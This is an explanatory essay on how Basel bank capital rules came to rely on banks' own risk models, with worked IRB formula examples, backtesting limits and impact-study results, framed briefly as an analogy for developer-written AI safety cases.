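# Banks' own risk models in capital rules: Basel II, the tightening after 2008, and the comparison with AI safety cases

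## Bank capital, risk weights and the turn to banks' own models

Bank capital rules set how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners rather than from depositors and other lenders. The amount depends mainly on how risky the bank's assets are. Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks measure much of that risk themselves, first for the securities and currencies they trade and later for their loans. A bank builds a statistical model, a public supervisor examines and approves it, and the model's outputs determine the bank's legal minimum capital. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and bank supervisors that agrees international standards, designed this arrangement, and each jurisdiction had to write it into its own law. Since the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Committee has spent much of its time restricting the models. This history is relevant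 to artificial intelligence because developers now write safety cases for their own systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Like a bank with its risk model, the developer supplies most of the evidence and has a stake in the result.

### What capital is for

A small bank might have assets of 100 million: 10 million in government bonds, 10 million in short-term loans to other banks, 40 million in home mortgages and 40 million in loans to businesses. Depositors supplied 95 million of the money behind these assets. The other 5 million is the bank's capital, which is what the bank owns minus what it owes. It belongs to the owners, who either paid it in when they bought shares or left it in the bank as undistributed profit. The bank has lent this money out along with the deposits, so "holding" capital,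 as people often call it, doesn't mean keeping it in a vault.

Capital absorbs losses when loans go bad. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 95 in deposits and 5 in capital from its owners. If borrowers fail to repay 3, the assets fall to 97, and the owners have 2 left after subtracting what the bank owes depositors. If borrowers fail to repay 8, the assets fall to 92, so the owners lose their 5 and somebody else has to cover the remaining 3.

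Owners nevertheless tend to want less capital because it raises the return on what they put in. If the bank makes a profit of 0.6 a year on capital of 5, the return is 12%. If the owners put up 10 and the bank took only 90 from depositors, it would save perhaps 0.1 in interest and make 0.7 on 10, or 7%. Part of the difference compensates owners for risk, because shares in a bank with less capital are riskier. In a textbook model without taxes or public guarantees, the owners would gain nothing by reducing capital.

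Public guarantees undermine that result. Under deposit insurance, a public fund repays the depositors of a failed bank, so they have little reason to ask how much capital the bank has or to demand more interest when it has little. Other lenders to a very large bank may expect the government to rescue it and be equally unconcerned. The owners then keep the gains of the good years, while the insurer or the taxpayer covers the missing 3 in the bad year. A bank's failure can also harm the public in ways that don't appear in its accounts, by frightening depositors at other banks or cutting off firms that have nowhere else to borrow. *The Impact of Capital Requirements on U.K. Bank Behaviour* (Ediz, Michael and Perraudin, 1998) lists lowering the cost of government deposit guarantees among the aims that some countries had in adopting international capital rules.

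In *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, a review of the evidence for the Basel Committee, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999) observe that a bank required to hold more equity than it would choose will naturally regard the requirement as a kind of tax. As with other taxes, the bank will spend money on ways to avoid it.

### Basel I and its five weights

The Basel Committee was set up at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany had disturbed international markets. By its own account, capital became its main business in the early 1980s, when the Latin American debt crisis raised fears that big international banks' capital ratios were falling as their risks grew. Governments also complained of unfair competition between banks from countries with strict capital rules and banks from countries with lax ones. The Committee responded to both concerns in 1988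 with *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*, now known as Basel I.

The simplest rule would have been a flat percentage of total assets. The Committee decided against relying on it, partly because a flat rule charges as much for a government bond as for a loan to a property developer and so discourages banks from keeping safe assets that they can sell quickly. It chose risk weights instead. A risk weight is a percentage by which a bank multiplies an asset to reflect its risk. The sum of all the assets after this multiplication is the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the capital requirement is a percentage of that sum. There were only five weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. For the small bank they work out like this:

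| Asset | Amount | Basel I weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds (industrial countries) | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Short-term loans to other banks | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Home mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Loans to businesses | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 62 |

The minimum was 8% of risk-weighted assets. The bank needed 4.96 (8% of 62) and had 5, so it just passed. Only half of the required capital had to be shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves. The rest could include certain long-term debts ranking behind the depositors, even though the Committee acknowledged that such debt absorbs losses only once a bank is being wound up. The bank could therefore have supported the whole 100 with 2.48 of owners' funds.

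Judging by average capital ratios, the Accord seems to have worked at first. Jackson and colleagues report that the major banks of the Group of Ten industrial countries raised their average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. It is hard to say how much of this increase the rule caused, since a common measure also made it easier for investors to punish the weaker banks.

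The problem lay in the risk weights. The Committee conceded that it had made "broad-brush judgements", and the broadest was the 100% weight for nearly every claim on the private sector. A loan to the soundest manufacturer carried the same weight as a loan to a restaurant about to close. Suppose the small bank's business loans all go to solid companies at 5% interest, and it replaces half of them with loans to shakier companies at 7%. Its income rises by 0.4. In a year when few of the new borrowers default, profit rises from 0.6 to about 1.0 and the return on capital from 12% to 20%, while risk-weighted assets stay at 62 and the capital requirement at 4.96. Jackson and colleagues call this cherry-picking, the oldest form of regulatory capital arbitrage.

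By the 1990s banks had a better way to look safer without shedding much risk. In a securitisation, a bank sells loans to a legally separate shell company, which pays for them by issuing bonds to investors. Suppose the small bank sold 20 of its best business loans this way, repaid deposits with the proceeds, and promised to cover losses of up to 3% of the pool, or 0.6. If the loans were good, that promise covered nearly all the expected losses, so most of the real risk stayed with the bank. Yet under the American version of the rules, the bank subtracted only the 0.6 from its capital and removed the full 20 from its risk-weighted assets. Its capital ratio rose from 8.1% (5 divided by 62) to 10.5% (4.4 divided by 42).

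Nobody could measure the full extent of this, but Federal Reserve staff roughly estimated that in March 1998 the ten largest American bank holding companies had more than $200 billion of non-mortgage securitisations outstanding, equal on average to over a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Banks also had smaller ways to reduce their capital requirements. For example, a loan to a bank outside the industrial countries had a risk weight of 100% if it ran for thirteen months and 20% if it ran for eleven. Jackson and colleagues note that banks also securitise for other reasons, such as cheaper funding. They found no reliable evidence either way on whether Basel I had made banks riskier overall, but they were confident that the capital ratios of some large banks were becoming less meaningful.

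### Why regulators turned to the banks' models

By then a big bank had two capital figures for a loan, one from the Basel weights and one from its own estimate of what the loan needed, which bankers call economic capital. For first-class borrowers, economic capital was often far lower. Banks exploited this gap through arbitrage, moving good loans off their books. If the regulator adopted something close to the bank's figure, the gap would narrow and banks would gain less by doing this. Cornford (2005), in *Basel II*, describes this closer fit between regulatory and economic capital as the main objective of the reform.

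Another argument for using banks' own models was that banks knew more about their borrowers than supervisors did. A bank has years of records on its borrowers and staff who specialize in studying them, while a supervisor writing a table of risk weights has to sort millions of different loans into a few categories, which go out of date. Ward (2002), although a critic, describes in *The Supervisory Approach* how conventional wisdom had moved for such reasons from crude rules towards relying on banks' own estimates and controls. The Committee had also set a precedent in 1996, when it agreed to let banks use their own value-at-risk models (estimates of a trading loss that a bank should exceed only rarely) to set capital for their trading desks, subject to the supervisor's approval.

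As a side benefit, the Committee hoped the rule would reward banks for managing risk well. Banks that invested in better measurement would qualify for the more advanced methods, which would generally require less capital. But the Committee also wanted the total capital in the banking system to stay about the same. These aims are hard to reconcile, because if banks that adopt models hold less capital and the total is not to fall, capital has to rise for other banks or other risks.

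The industry's influence is harder to weigh. Banks participated heavily in the consultation. The Committee received more than 250 comments on its January 2001 proposals and then delayed the start date, partly out of a wish "to continue working cooperatively with the industry", according to Investment Executive's *Basel committee delaying implementation of accord*. Cornford notes that the Committee rewrote the risk-weight formulas for several kinds of loan after criticism, and that many of its later adjustments increased flexibility. This does not prove that banks persuaded the Committee to act against its own judgement. Much of the criticism was technically sound, and in 1988 the Committee had rejected comments that would have weakened its definition of capital. Still, the people best equipped to argue about the formulas mostly worked for firms that would gain from lower risk weights.

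### The three pillars and the menu

The Committee published its first proposal in June 1999 and the agreed text, Basel II, in June 2004. Basel II has three pillars, the first of which is the minimum capital requirement. The second is supervisory review, in which the supervisor judges whether a bank's own assessment of its capital needs is good enough and can demand more than the minimum. The third requires banks to publish information about their risks so that investors can penalise reckless banks.

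Under the first pillar, banks could choose between methods of calculating their capital requirements. The simplest method for loans was the standardised approach, in which the regulator set the risk weights, now with the help of credit rating agencies. Under the alternative, the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, the bank put its own estimates of loan risk into a formula set by the regulator. The IRB approach had two versions. For a loan to a company, a bank on the foundation version estimated the probability that the borrower would default within a year (the probability of default) and took the other main inputs from the regulator. A bank on the advanced version also estimated the share of the loan it would lose in a default (the loss given default). The Committee added a new charge for operational risk, such as fraud and systems failures, again with three methods of increasing sophistication.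 Trading desks kept their models from 1996.

Basel II kept the minimum at 8% of risk-weighted assets. In a hypothetical case where the small bank's approved models cut the average weight on its mortgages from 50% to 20%, its risk-weighted assets would fall from 62 to 50 and its capital requirement from 4.96 to 4. The owners could take out the spare capital, or the bank could keep its capital at 5 and lend another 62.5 in mortgages. If it lent the full amount, it would have total assets of 162.5 and meet the minimum exactly, but its capital would be about 3% of total assets, down from 5%. This is how the system was meant to work if the mortgages really are that safe, but if the models underestimate the risk, the capital ratio will give little sign of it.

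The Committee took precautions against a fall in total required capital. Cornford records a plan to multiply IRB requirements by a scaling factor, provisionally 1.06, if such a fall looked likely. For a transition period, banks on the advanced methods also had to keep calculating their Basel I requirement, and their capital could not drop below a shrinking percentage of it.

### The warnings of 2001

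When the Committee asked for comments on the January 2001 draft, seven academics, most of them at the London School of Economics, replied with *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001). They accepted that the old Accord had real defects and that finer weights would fix some of them, but they worried most about letting banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed.

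Such models, they argued, treat risk like the weather, which forecasts don't affect. But market prices move because banks and other investors buy and sell. On a calm day their trades more or less cancel out. In a crisis, banks with similar models see the same rise in measured risk and sell the same things at once, which pushes prices down and measured risk up again. The paper's example is October 1998, when the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days as investors who had all made the same bet got out together. In simulations that two of the academics had run with a colleague, a capital rule based on value-at-risk could even bring down a market that would otherwise have survived, because it restricted the investors who would have bought. The simulations used a stylised model and show only that such a collapse is possible. The trading episodes are better evidence that investors crowd into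 the same trades, although no capital rule had caused the crowding in those cases.

A related complaint was that estimates of default risk drop in a boom, when few borrowers fail, and jump in a recession. Capital requirements tied to them would let banks lend most freely just before a downturn and force them to cut back once it began. Daníelsson and colleagues thought this tendency, known as procyclicality, was serious enough to defeat the purpose of the rules. They also pointed out that a test set at the 99% level deals with losses that occur two or three times a year, whereas systemic crises are far rarer. They doubted that supervisors in poorer countries could ever match the teams of statisticians that banks were hiring, and they suspected that the new operational risk charge was meant to make up for the reduction in capital that the models would allow. They called for the proposals to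 be reconsidered "before it is too late".

Nearly all of this criticism concerns models that fail even when banks use them honestly. The paper has much less on banks manipulating their numbers to hold less capital, though it mentions that a bank could use options to move its risk into the part of the loss range that value-at-risk doesn't measure. Another early critique, *The New Basel Capital Accord; The Devil is in the (Calibration) Details*, came closer to addressing motive, warning that the proposals might give banks a reason to distort their loan-loss provisions, the sums they set aside for bad loans.

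The Committee kept the design. Its secretary general, Danièle Nouy, had already defended the draft's complexity, saying it reflected financial innovation and the need for more risk-sensitive rules. Cornford reports that John Hawke, who as United States Comptroller of the Currency would have to help enforce the rules, called the 2003 version "mind-numbing in its complexity".

### What was agreed and what was in force

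Each Basel agreement took years to come into use, and the delay was longest in the United States. Accounts of the financial crisis often wrongly assume that banks everywhere had been using Basel II since 2004.

| Rule | Agreed | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I | July 1988 | Interim minimum of 7.25% at the end of 1990; full 8% at the end of 1992 |
| Market Risk Amendment (models for trading desks) | January 1996 | End of 1997 |
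| Basel II in the European Union | June 2004 | January 2007; most advanced methods from January 2008 |
| Basel II in the United States | June 2004 | Final rule in December 2007; first banks' official ratios in 2014 |

Central bank governors and heads of supervision endorsed Basel II in June 2004, but their endorsement had no legal force in any country. The Committee planned for the simpler methods to be ready by the end of 2006 and the advanced ones a year later, and the European Union kept roughly to that plan. When interbank lending seized up in August 2007, loan models had therefore been setting legal requirements in Europe for eight months at most, and many of the loans that went bad had been made under Basel I. Wood, in *Basel II backlash*, found officials calling for a review of the new rules before banks had fully adopted them.

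American regulators planned to apply Basel II to only about twenty banks and keep the rest on rules derived from the 1988 Accord. Even those banks first had to run the new calculations alongside the old ones, and none of them used its loan models for its official capital ratio until 2014. The fixed weights of 1988 therefore determined how much capital American commercial banks needed against the mortgages they made and held during the housing boom. Commercial banks did use models to calculate capital for their trading desks, under the 1996 amendment, and the large Wall Street investment banks used models under a separate programme run by the securities regulator.

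## How the Basel II formula turns a bank's estimates into a capital requirement

A bank on the IRB approach influenced its capital requirement through the numbers it put into the Basel Committee's formula, up to four for each loan. It could not change the formula or substitute its own credit model, however good that model was.

### The inputs and who supplied them

For the probability of default (PD), Basel II counted a borrower as in default once a material payment was more than 90 days late, or earlier if the bank thought full repayment unlikely. The loss given default (LGD) is net of what the bank gets for any collateral, but includes the costs of collection. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe if it defaulted. It can exceed today's debt, because a company may draw on an unused credit line before defaulting. The last input, maturity, is roughly the remaining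 life of the loan in years.

For loans to companies, the foundation and advanced versions differed in how many of these numbers came from the bank. The Basel Committee's *The First Pillar*, the part of the June 2006 framework that deals with minimum capital, divides the work like this:

| Input | Foundation version | Advanced version |
|---|---|---|
| PD | Bank's estimate | Bank's estimate |
| LGD | Regulator's figure: 45% for an ordinary unsecured loan, 75% for one that ranks behind other debts, less with good collateral | Bank's estimate |
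| EAD | Amount drawn plus, in most cases, 75% of any committed credit line not yet used | Amount drawn plus the bank's estimate of further drawing |
| Maturity | Usually 2.5 years for every loan | Bank's calculation from the repayment schedule, between 1 and 5 years in most cases |
| Formula | Regulator's | Regulator's |

Under the foundation version, a company that has drawn 4 million of a 10 million credit line has an EAD of 8.5 million, which is the 4 million plus 75% of the undrawn 6 million.

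The IRB approach had no foundation version for mortgages, credit cards and other loans to households, so a bank using it for these loans had to estimate PD, LGD and EAD itself.

### Capital for one year in a thousand

Suppose a bank has lent 100 million to companies, each with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%. Its expected loss, the amount it loses in an average year, is 1% × 45% × 100 million, or 0.45 million. The bank treats this as a cost of doing business and covers it through interest and provisions. Capital is for unexpected loss, the amount by which losses in a bad year exceed the average. Earlier drafts of Basel II required capital for both. The final version required it only for unexpected loss, but a bank whose provisions fell short of its expected loss had to deduct the difference from its capital.

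The Basel Committee then set the confidence level at 99.9%, meaning that losses should exceed a bank's capital on average once in a thousand years (*An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions*, 2005). The Committee acknowledged that this might seem high. It chose this level partly because some of what counted as capital was debt, which absorbs losses less well than the owners' money, and partly because the banks' estimates and the model itself were bound to contain errors.

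Nobody has a thousand years of loan records, so the size of the loss has to come from a model. The formula's model builds on work by the economists Robert Merton and Oldrich Vasicek. Merton treated a borrower as defaulting when its assets are worth less than its debts. The model represents each borrower's fortunes over the coming year as a score drawn from a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A borrower with a PD of 1% defaults if its score is below −2.33, because 1% of the curve lies below that value.

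The score has two parts. One is the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower. The other is the borrower's own luck. A correlation, R, sets the mix:

```
score = √R × economy + √(1 − R) × own luck
```

In a portfolio of very many small loans, borrowers' good and bad luck cancel out, and the share who default depends almost entirely on the economy. The formula therefore finds the once-in-a-thousand-years loss by setting the economy to −3.09, because a bell curve yields a lower value one time in a thousand. For a PD of 1%, the formula sets R at about 0.19, so an economy this bad lowers every borrower's score by 1.36. A borrower then defaults if its own luck is worse than −1.08, which is true of about 14% of borrowers, compared with the 1% who default in an average year.

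The full formula for a company loan does this calculation, takes off the expected loss and then adjusts for maturity:

```
K = [ LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD ]
    × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w),   w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

risk-weighted assets = 12.5 × K × EAD
```

K is the capital requirement as a share of the exposure, and M is the maturity. N(x) is the share of the bell curve below x, and G is its inverse, so G(0.01) is −2.33 and G(0.999) is 3.09. The 12.5 in the last line is 1 divided by 8%. It turns the capital requirement into a risk weight, which the bank multiplies by 8% to get the capital requirement back.

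The correlation R runs from 24% for the safest companies down to 12% for the riskiest. The reasoning is that a weak company usually fails because of its own problems, while a strong one tends to fail only when the economy is in trouble. The Basel Committee took these values from company accounts and default records held by supervisors in the Group of Ten countries. It also lowered R by up to four percentage points for companies with annual sales below €50 million, though it conceded that the evidence on size was not completely conclusive.

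The maturity adjustment raises the capital requirement for longer loans because the borrower's credit quality has more time to deteriorate. A loan loses value when the borrower's prospects worsen, even if the borrower never defaults. For a one-year loan, the adjustment equals 1 and has no effect. It grows with maturity, and proportionally more for safe borrowers, whose credit quality has more room to decline. The constants in b come from a curve that the Committee fitted to the output of another credit model, similar to the commercial product KMV Portfolio Manager.

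The Basel Committee deliberately simplified the formula by using a single factor for the economy, which makes the capital for a loan depend only on that loan, whatever else the bank has lent. According to the Committee, taking the bank's other loans into account would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. The drawback is that a bank with all its borrowers in one declining industry gets the same risk weights as a bank with borrowers in many industries, as long as the borrowers' PDs and LGDs are the same. The Committee set the formula for well-diversified banks and left supervisors to deal with the others under the second pillar.

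### A loan book of 100 million

Here is the calculation for the 100 million of company loans, with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. The two columns differ only in the PD that the bank reports.

| Step (amounts in millions) | PD 1% | PD 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the once-in-a-thousand-years recession | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that recession | 6.31 | 4.40 |
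| Minus expected loss | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Unexpected loss | 5.86 | 4.17 |
| Maturity adjustment | × 1.26 | × 1.33 |
| Capital requirement | 7.39 | 5.57 |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

These risk weights match the 92.32% and 69.61% in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights*, a table annexed to the framework. The June 2006 text also applied the scaling factor of 1.06 to all risk-weighted assets from the IRB approach for loans, which raises the requirements to 7.83 million and 5.90 million. The figures below leave this factor out because it increases every IRB result by the same 6%.

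Halving the PD estimate lowers the bank's capital requirement by 1.8 million, or a quarter. For a book of 200 equal loans, that means forecasting one default a year instead of two. The lower estimate also halves the expected loss, and therefore the provisions the bank needs to avoid a deduction from its capital.

LGD matters even more, because the requirement is proportional to it. If a bank on the advanced version estimates that it would lose 30% of a defaulted loan instead of 45%, and the PD stays at 1%, the requirement falls by a third, from 7.39 million to 4.92 million. If the bank also lowers its PD estimate to 0.5%, the requirement for the same loans under the same formula is 3.71 million, about half the original figure.

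Both sets of estimates could be honest, since two competent analysts looking at the same few years of records might well differ by this much. An outside investor, who has neither the borrowers' files nor the bank's default records, could hardly tell which set was more accurate. The regulator had fixed the formula, but modest changes in the bank's estimates, which few outsiders could check, greatly changed the capital requirement.

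The 99.9% level did give some protection against mistakes. For example, a bank might report a PD of 0.5% when the true PD is 1%. If the loans have a one-year maturity, so that no maturity adjustment applies, losses would still use up the bank's capital and provisions only about once in 250 years under the model's assumptions. The intended frequency is once in 1,000 years. But both frequencies depend on the assumptions that a bell curve describes deep recessions correctly and that the correlations are right.

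### The same calculation for mortgages

The formula is simpler for home mortgages because the correlation is always 15% and there is no maturity adjustment. The table compares 100 million of mortgages under the fixed weight of Basel I, the fixed weight that Basel II's standardised approach gave to well-secured mortgages, and the IRB formula with various inputs.

| Method | Risk weight | Capital (millions) |
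|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 50% | 4.00 |
| Basel II, standardised approach | 35% | 2.80 |
| IRB, PD 1%, LGD 45% | 56.4% | 4.51 |
| IRB, PD 1%, LGD 25% | 31.3% | 2.51 |
| IRB, PD 0.5%, LGD 25% | 19.5% | 1.56 |
| IRB, PD 0.5%, LGD 10% | 7.8% | 0.62 |

The formula isn't lenient by construction. A bank that expected to lose 45% on a defaulted mortgage would have needed more capital than under Basel I. But a mortgage lender has a house to sell, and if prices have been rising for years, its records will show that it loses little even when borrowers default. With a PD of 0.5% and an LGD of 25%, the risk weight is about 20%, the figure assumed earlier for the small bank with approved models. With an LGD of 10%, the lender needs less than a sixth of the capital that Basel I required. The Committee knew that house prices move in long cycles and that a few years of data could miss a fall. For this reason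 it did not let banks go below 10% for mortgage LGDs during the first three years, and it set a minimum PD of 0.03% for both companies and households. (Basel III later tightened such minimum values.)

Although the Basel Committee set the 15% correlation for mortgages itself, it relied partly on how much capital banks already believed they needed. It had used supervisors' records of defaults to set the correlations for company loans, but it "reverse engineered" those for household loans, in its words, partly from the economic capital figures of large international banks. It took the capital that the banks' own models assigned to their loans and looked for the correlation at which the Basel formula would give about the same answer. It did the same with supervisors' records of past losses.

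### What a bank had to show

The June 2006 text sets out the conditions for a supervisor's approval in well over a hundred numbered paragraphs. A bank had to meet them at the outset and continue to do so. If it later fell short, it had to produce a plan to fix the shortfall or show that it was immaterial.

Many of the conditions concerned the evidence behind a bank's estimates. PDs for companies had to be long-run averages of yearly default rates, based on at least five years of data. LGDs required at least seven years of data for companies, ideally covering a whole economic cycle, and at least five for household loans. LGDs also had to reflect downturn losses where these were likely to be worse than average. The bank had to add a margin of conservatism to its estimates, larger where the data were poor. The Basel Committee put the burden of proof on the bank, which had to satisfy its supervisor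 that a model predicted well and did not distort the capital requirement.

Other conditions dealt with conflicts of interest inside the bank. Someone who did not directly gain from making the loan had to assign or approve the borrower's rating. A unit separate from the lending staff had to run the rating system, and internal audit or a similar function had to review it every year. The board or one of its committees had to approve the main parts of the system. These rules prevented the loan officer from deciding the rating alone, but everyone involved still worked for the bank, which gained from a lower capital requirement.

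Banks also had to pass what supervisors call the use test. A bank had to use its ratings and estimates in its own business, such as in approving loans and managing risk, and not only to calculate capital. It normally had to have used a broadly similar rating system for three years before it qualified. The test makes sense because a bank that lowers its PDs to save capital will misjudge its own borrowers if it also uses those PDs to make lending decisions. But a bank could use different estimates for some purposes, such as setting interest rates, if it documented the differences and convinced the supervisor that they were reasonable.

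Supervisors could also relax the data rules for the first three years. A bank starting in January 2007 might need only two years of data for its mortgage PDs and LGDs, and it would learn little about a bust from two more years of a housing boom. Even after that, a bank could give older household data less weight if it persuaded the supervisor that recent years were the better guide. The required stress test was not very demanding either. It had to cover at least a mild recession, and the Committee's example was two consecutive quarters of zero growth.

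The Basel II text left many details open. It required banks to add a margin of conservatism to their estimates but gave no figure for it, and the Basel Committee stated that it did not want to dictate how banks ran their risk management. Each national supervisor had to develop its own review procedures. Much therefore depended on whether supervisors could recognise estimates that were too low.

### Why low default rates are hard to check

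Backtesting checks a bank's estimates by comparing the predicted default rate with the share of borrowers who later default. European Union law still requires it, as *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a European Banking Authority staff paper, points out, but it works very slowly for safe loans.

If the bank with the 200 equal loans reports a PD of 0.5% when the true PD is 1%, it predicts one default a year when the true average is two. If we assume for now that defaults are independent, there is a 40% chance of one default or none in any given year, so a single year's defaults are not enough to tell whether the bank's estimate is too low.

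Over five years, the bank's estimate implies five defaults, while the true average is ten. A supervisor that wants to keep the chance of wrongly accusing an accurate bank below 5% can object only if it sees at least ten defaults in that time. With a true PD of 1%, it therefore has about a 54% chance of catching a bank whose estimate is half the true rate.

Low estimates are much harder to detect for very safe borrowers. Suppose the bank reports a default probability of 0.05% and the true figure is 0.1%. Over five years, the bank's estimate implies an average of half a default, and the true average is one. The supervisor would have to see three defaults before objecting, which happens only 8% of the time. It would need 50 years of records to get back to a 54% chance of detecting the error. Yet a low estimate saves the largest share of capital on these borrowers. In the Basel Committee's table,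 halving the estimate from 0.1% to 0.05% cuts the risk weight for a company loan from 29.65% to 19.65%, a reduction of a third, while halving it from 1% to 0.5% cuts the risk weight by a quarter.

More borrowers would help, but less than one might expect, because defaults come in waves. The formula includes a correlation for this reason. On the formula's own assumptions, a huge book of company loans with a true PD of 1% has a default rate below 0.5% in about half of all years, and occasional terrible years pull the average up to 1%. A bank that reported a PD of 0.5% would therefore look accurate or even cautious about half the time. A supervisor could just as easily doubt a correct estimate, because a book with a true PD of 0.5% should still have a default rate of 2% or more about one year in twenty. If the supervisor questioned that result, the bank could reply that it had been a bad year,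 and it might be right. The supervisor needs more years of data, preferably including a recession or two.

LGDs are even harder to test, because only loans that default provide data on them, and collecting on those loans can take years. *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems (revised)* (2005), a Basel Committee working paper published shortly before Basel II began, described the literature on checking LGDs as relatively scarce.

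Banks and regulators knew about the problem. The Joint Industry Working Group's *Low Default Portfolios* (2005), a discussion paper written for talks with regulators, argued that a lack of statistical data should not exclude such loans from the IRB approach, partly because banks held so many of them. The argument was reasonable, since defaults are rare among these borrowers mainly because they are good borrowers, and excluding them would have returned some of the safest loans to cruder risk weights. But accepting it meant letting banks set capital with estimates they could not confirm from their own records. The Committee responded to the industry's concerns with a newsletter, *Validation of low-default portfolios in the Basel II Framework* (2005), and its guidelines still cover such loans in 2026.

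The 2005 working paper also suggested checking a bank's estimates against outside sources, including other banks' ratings. It described this as especially promising for supervisors, who can see the ratings of several banks at once. If one bank gives a company a PD of 0.1% and another gives it 0.4%, the supervisor can tell that something is wrong without waiting for a default. The supervisor still doesn't know which bank has made the mistake, and if every bank is too optimistic about the same borrowers, the comparison won't reveal the error.

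## What the models did to capital before the crisis: the American trial of 2004–05 and Northern Rock

American regulators tested the advanced IRB approach before adopting it. In October 2004, four months after central bankers endorsed Basel II, the regulators asked large banks to calculate what their minimum capital would be under the new formula. Twenty-six institutions sent in figures for this exercise, the fourth Quantitative Impact Study (QIS-4), which had no effect on any bank's actual requirement.

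### The American results

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of Thrift Supervision ran the study. Their *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006) puts the fall in the 26 banks' combined minimum capital requirement at 15.5%, and the fall at the median bank at 26%. The combined figure weights each bank by its required capital, so the gap means that the biggest banks tended to get smaller reductions. For Tier 1 capital, the core part that consists mostly of shareholders' equity, the combined fall is 22% and the median 31%.

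The averages hide large differences between types of loan:

| Type of loan | Share of requirement under Basel I | Change, all banks combined | Change, median bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit lines | 6.1% | −74.3% | −78.6% |
| Other home mortgages | 11.1% | −61.4% | −72.7% |
| Commercial property let to tenants | 4.0% | −41.4% | −52.5% |
| Small businesses | 4.6% | −26.6% | −27.1% |
| Companies, banks and governments | 33.9% | −21.9% | −29.7% |
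| Other consumer loans | 6.0% | −6.5% | −35.2% |
| Credit cards | 6.1% | +66.0% | +62.8% |

The table uses a slightly different measure, which includes the reserves a bank needs for expected losses. On that measure the combined requirement fell by 12.5%. The two kinds of home loan lowered it by 11.4 percentage points, although they had made up only about a sixth of the old requirement. Credit cards added 4.0 points and the new charge for operational risk added 9.2. Without the operational risk charge, the banks' requirement would have fallen by more than a fifth.

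Much of this was what the Basel Committee intended. Basel I gave a mortgage half the weight of a credit card balance, and few bankers thought the difference in risk was that small. But the size of the fall in the mortgage figures was doubtful. The median bank put the PD of its ordinary mortgages at 0.52% and the LGD at 15.8%, after years of rising house prices. The average risk weight across all the banks was 21.6%, so they would need 1.73 of capital and reserves for every 100 of mortgages. That amount was supposed to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. Federal Reserve statistics show that American commercial banks wrote off roughly 2% of their home loans in 2009 and about the same again in 2010. The comparison is a little unfair to the banks, because lending standards got worse after 2004 and sound models would have reflected some of that. Even so, a margin meant for the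 worst year in a thousand should not have been this close to the losses in a recession five years later.

### The same loans at different banks

The banks also disagreed with each other. Even excluding the highest and lowest quarters of banks on each measure, average mortgage risk weights ranged from 8.4% to 24.0%, and reported loss given default on home equity lines ranged from 17.4% to 51.1%.

Because banks have different customers, the agencies made two further checks that compared banks on the same loans. The first used shared national credits, which are large loans that a lead bank divides among several lenders. The capital that lenders assigned to the same loan varied significantly, and some banks consistently assigned less than others. In the second check, the agencies asked several banks to rate specific mortgages that the agencies described. One was a loan at least three years old,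 for 80% of the home's value, with a rate fixed for the first five years, to a borrower with a credit score of 720. The banks again gave materially different answers. The agencies concluded that differences in data and method mattered more than differences in the loans.

Some of these differences would have disappeared once banks followed the rules. Only a handful had adjusted any of their LGDs for a downturn, as Basel II required. Some counted only the accounting loss on a defaulted loan and left out the cost of collecting it. Many had less than the required five to seven years of data, often with no recession in it. Other differences came from choices that Basel II allowed, so two banks could both comply and still need different amounts of capital. A bank could use its own loan records or somebody else's, could choose among discount rates for money it recovered years after a default, and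 could let its ratings follow the economy closely or loosely.

Other errors pushed requirements up. Most banks lacked systems that could identify all the collateral and guarantees that would have lowered their requirements, and a few with poor data had deliberately guessed high. The agencies could not tell whether the overall result was too low or too high. They estimated that requirements for some kinds of loan might rise or fall by 20% or more over an ordinary economic cycle, which gave some support to the academics who had warned in 2001 about procyclicality.

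QIS-4 is weak evidence about manipulation. Supervisors had not vetted the banks' estimates, and no money depended on them. A bank that wanted a lenient formula might have done better to report high numbers, since low ones could alarm regulators into tightening it. The spread is better evidence of how much estimates could differ before anyone had a reason to exploit that freedom.

### The international study

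The Basel Committee ran a fifth study in 31 other countries in late 2005 and added what it could of the American data. Its *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006) estimated that the minimum capital requirement of large international banks in the Group of Ten countries would fall by 6.8% on average if each bank used the method it was most likely to adopt. For smaller banks in those countries, the requirement would fall by 11.3%, and for the few of them likely to adopt the advanced IRB approach, by 26.7%.

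Home mortgages were again the main reason for the result. Outside the United States, large banks on either version of the IRB approach would need 64.4% less capital for these loans. The Committee also compared methods at the same banks and found that large banks would need 13.3% less capital under the foundation version than under the standardised approach, and a further 5.1% less under the advanced version. The Committee had planned these differences as a reward for better risk measurement.

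As in the American study, banks had difficulty accounting for downturns. Few had fully allowed for one in their LGD estimates, and the Committee thought many had underestimated its effect, mostly because their records didn't include one. Large European banks put their average mortgage LGD at 16.1%.

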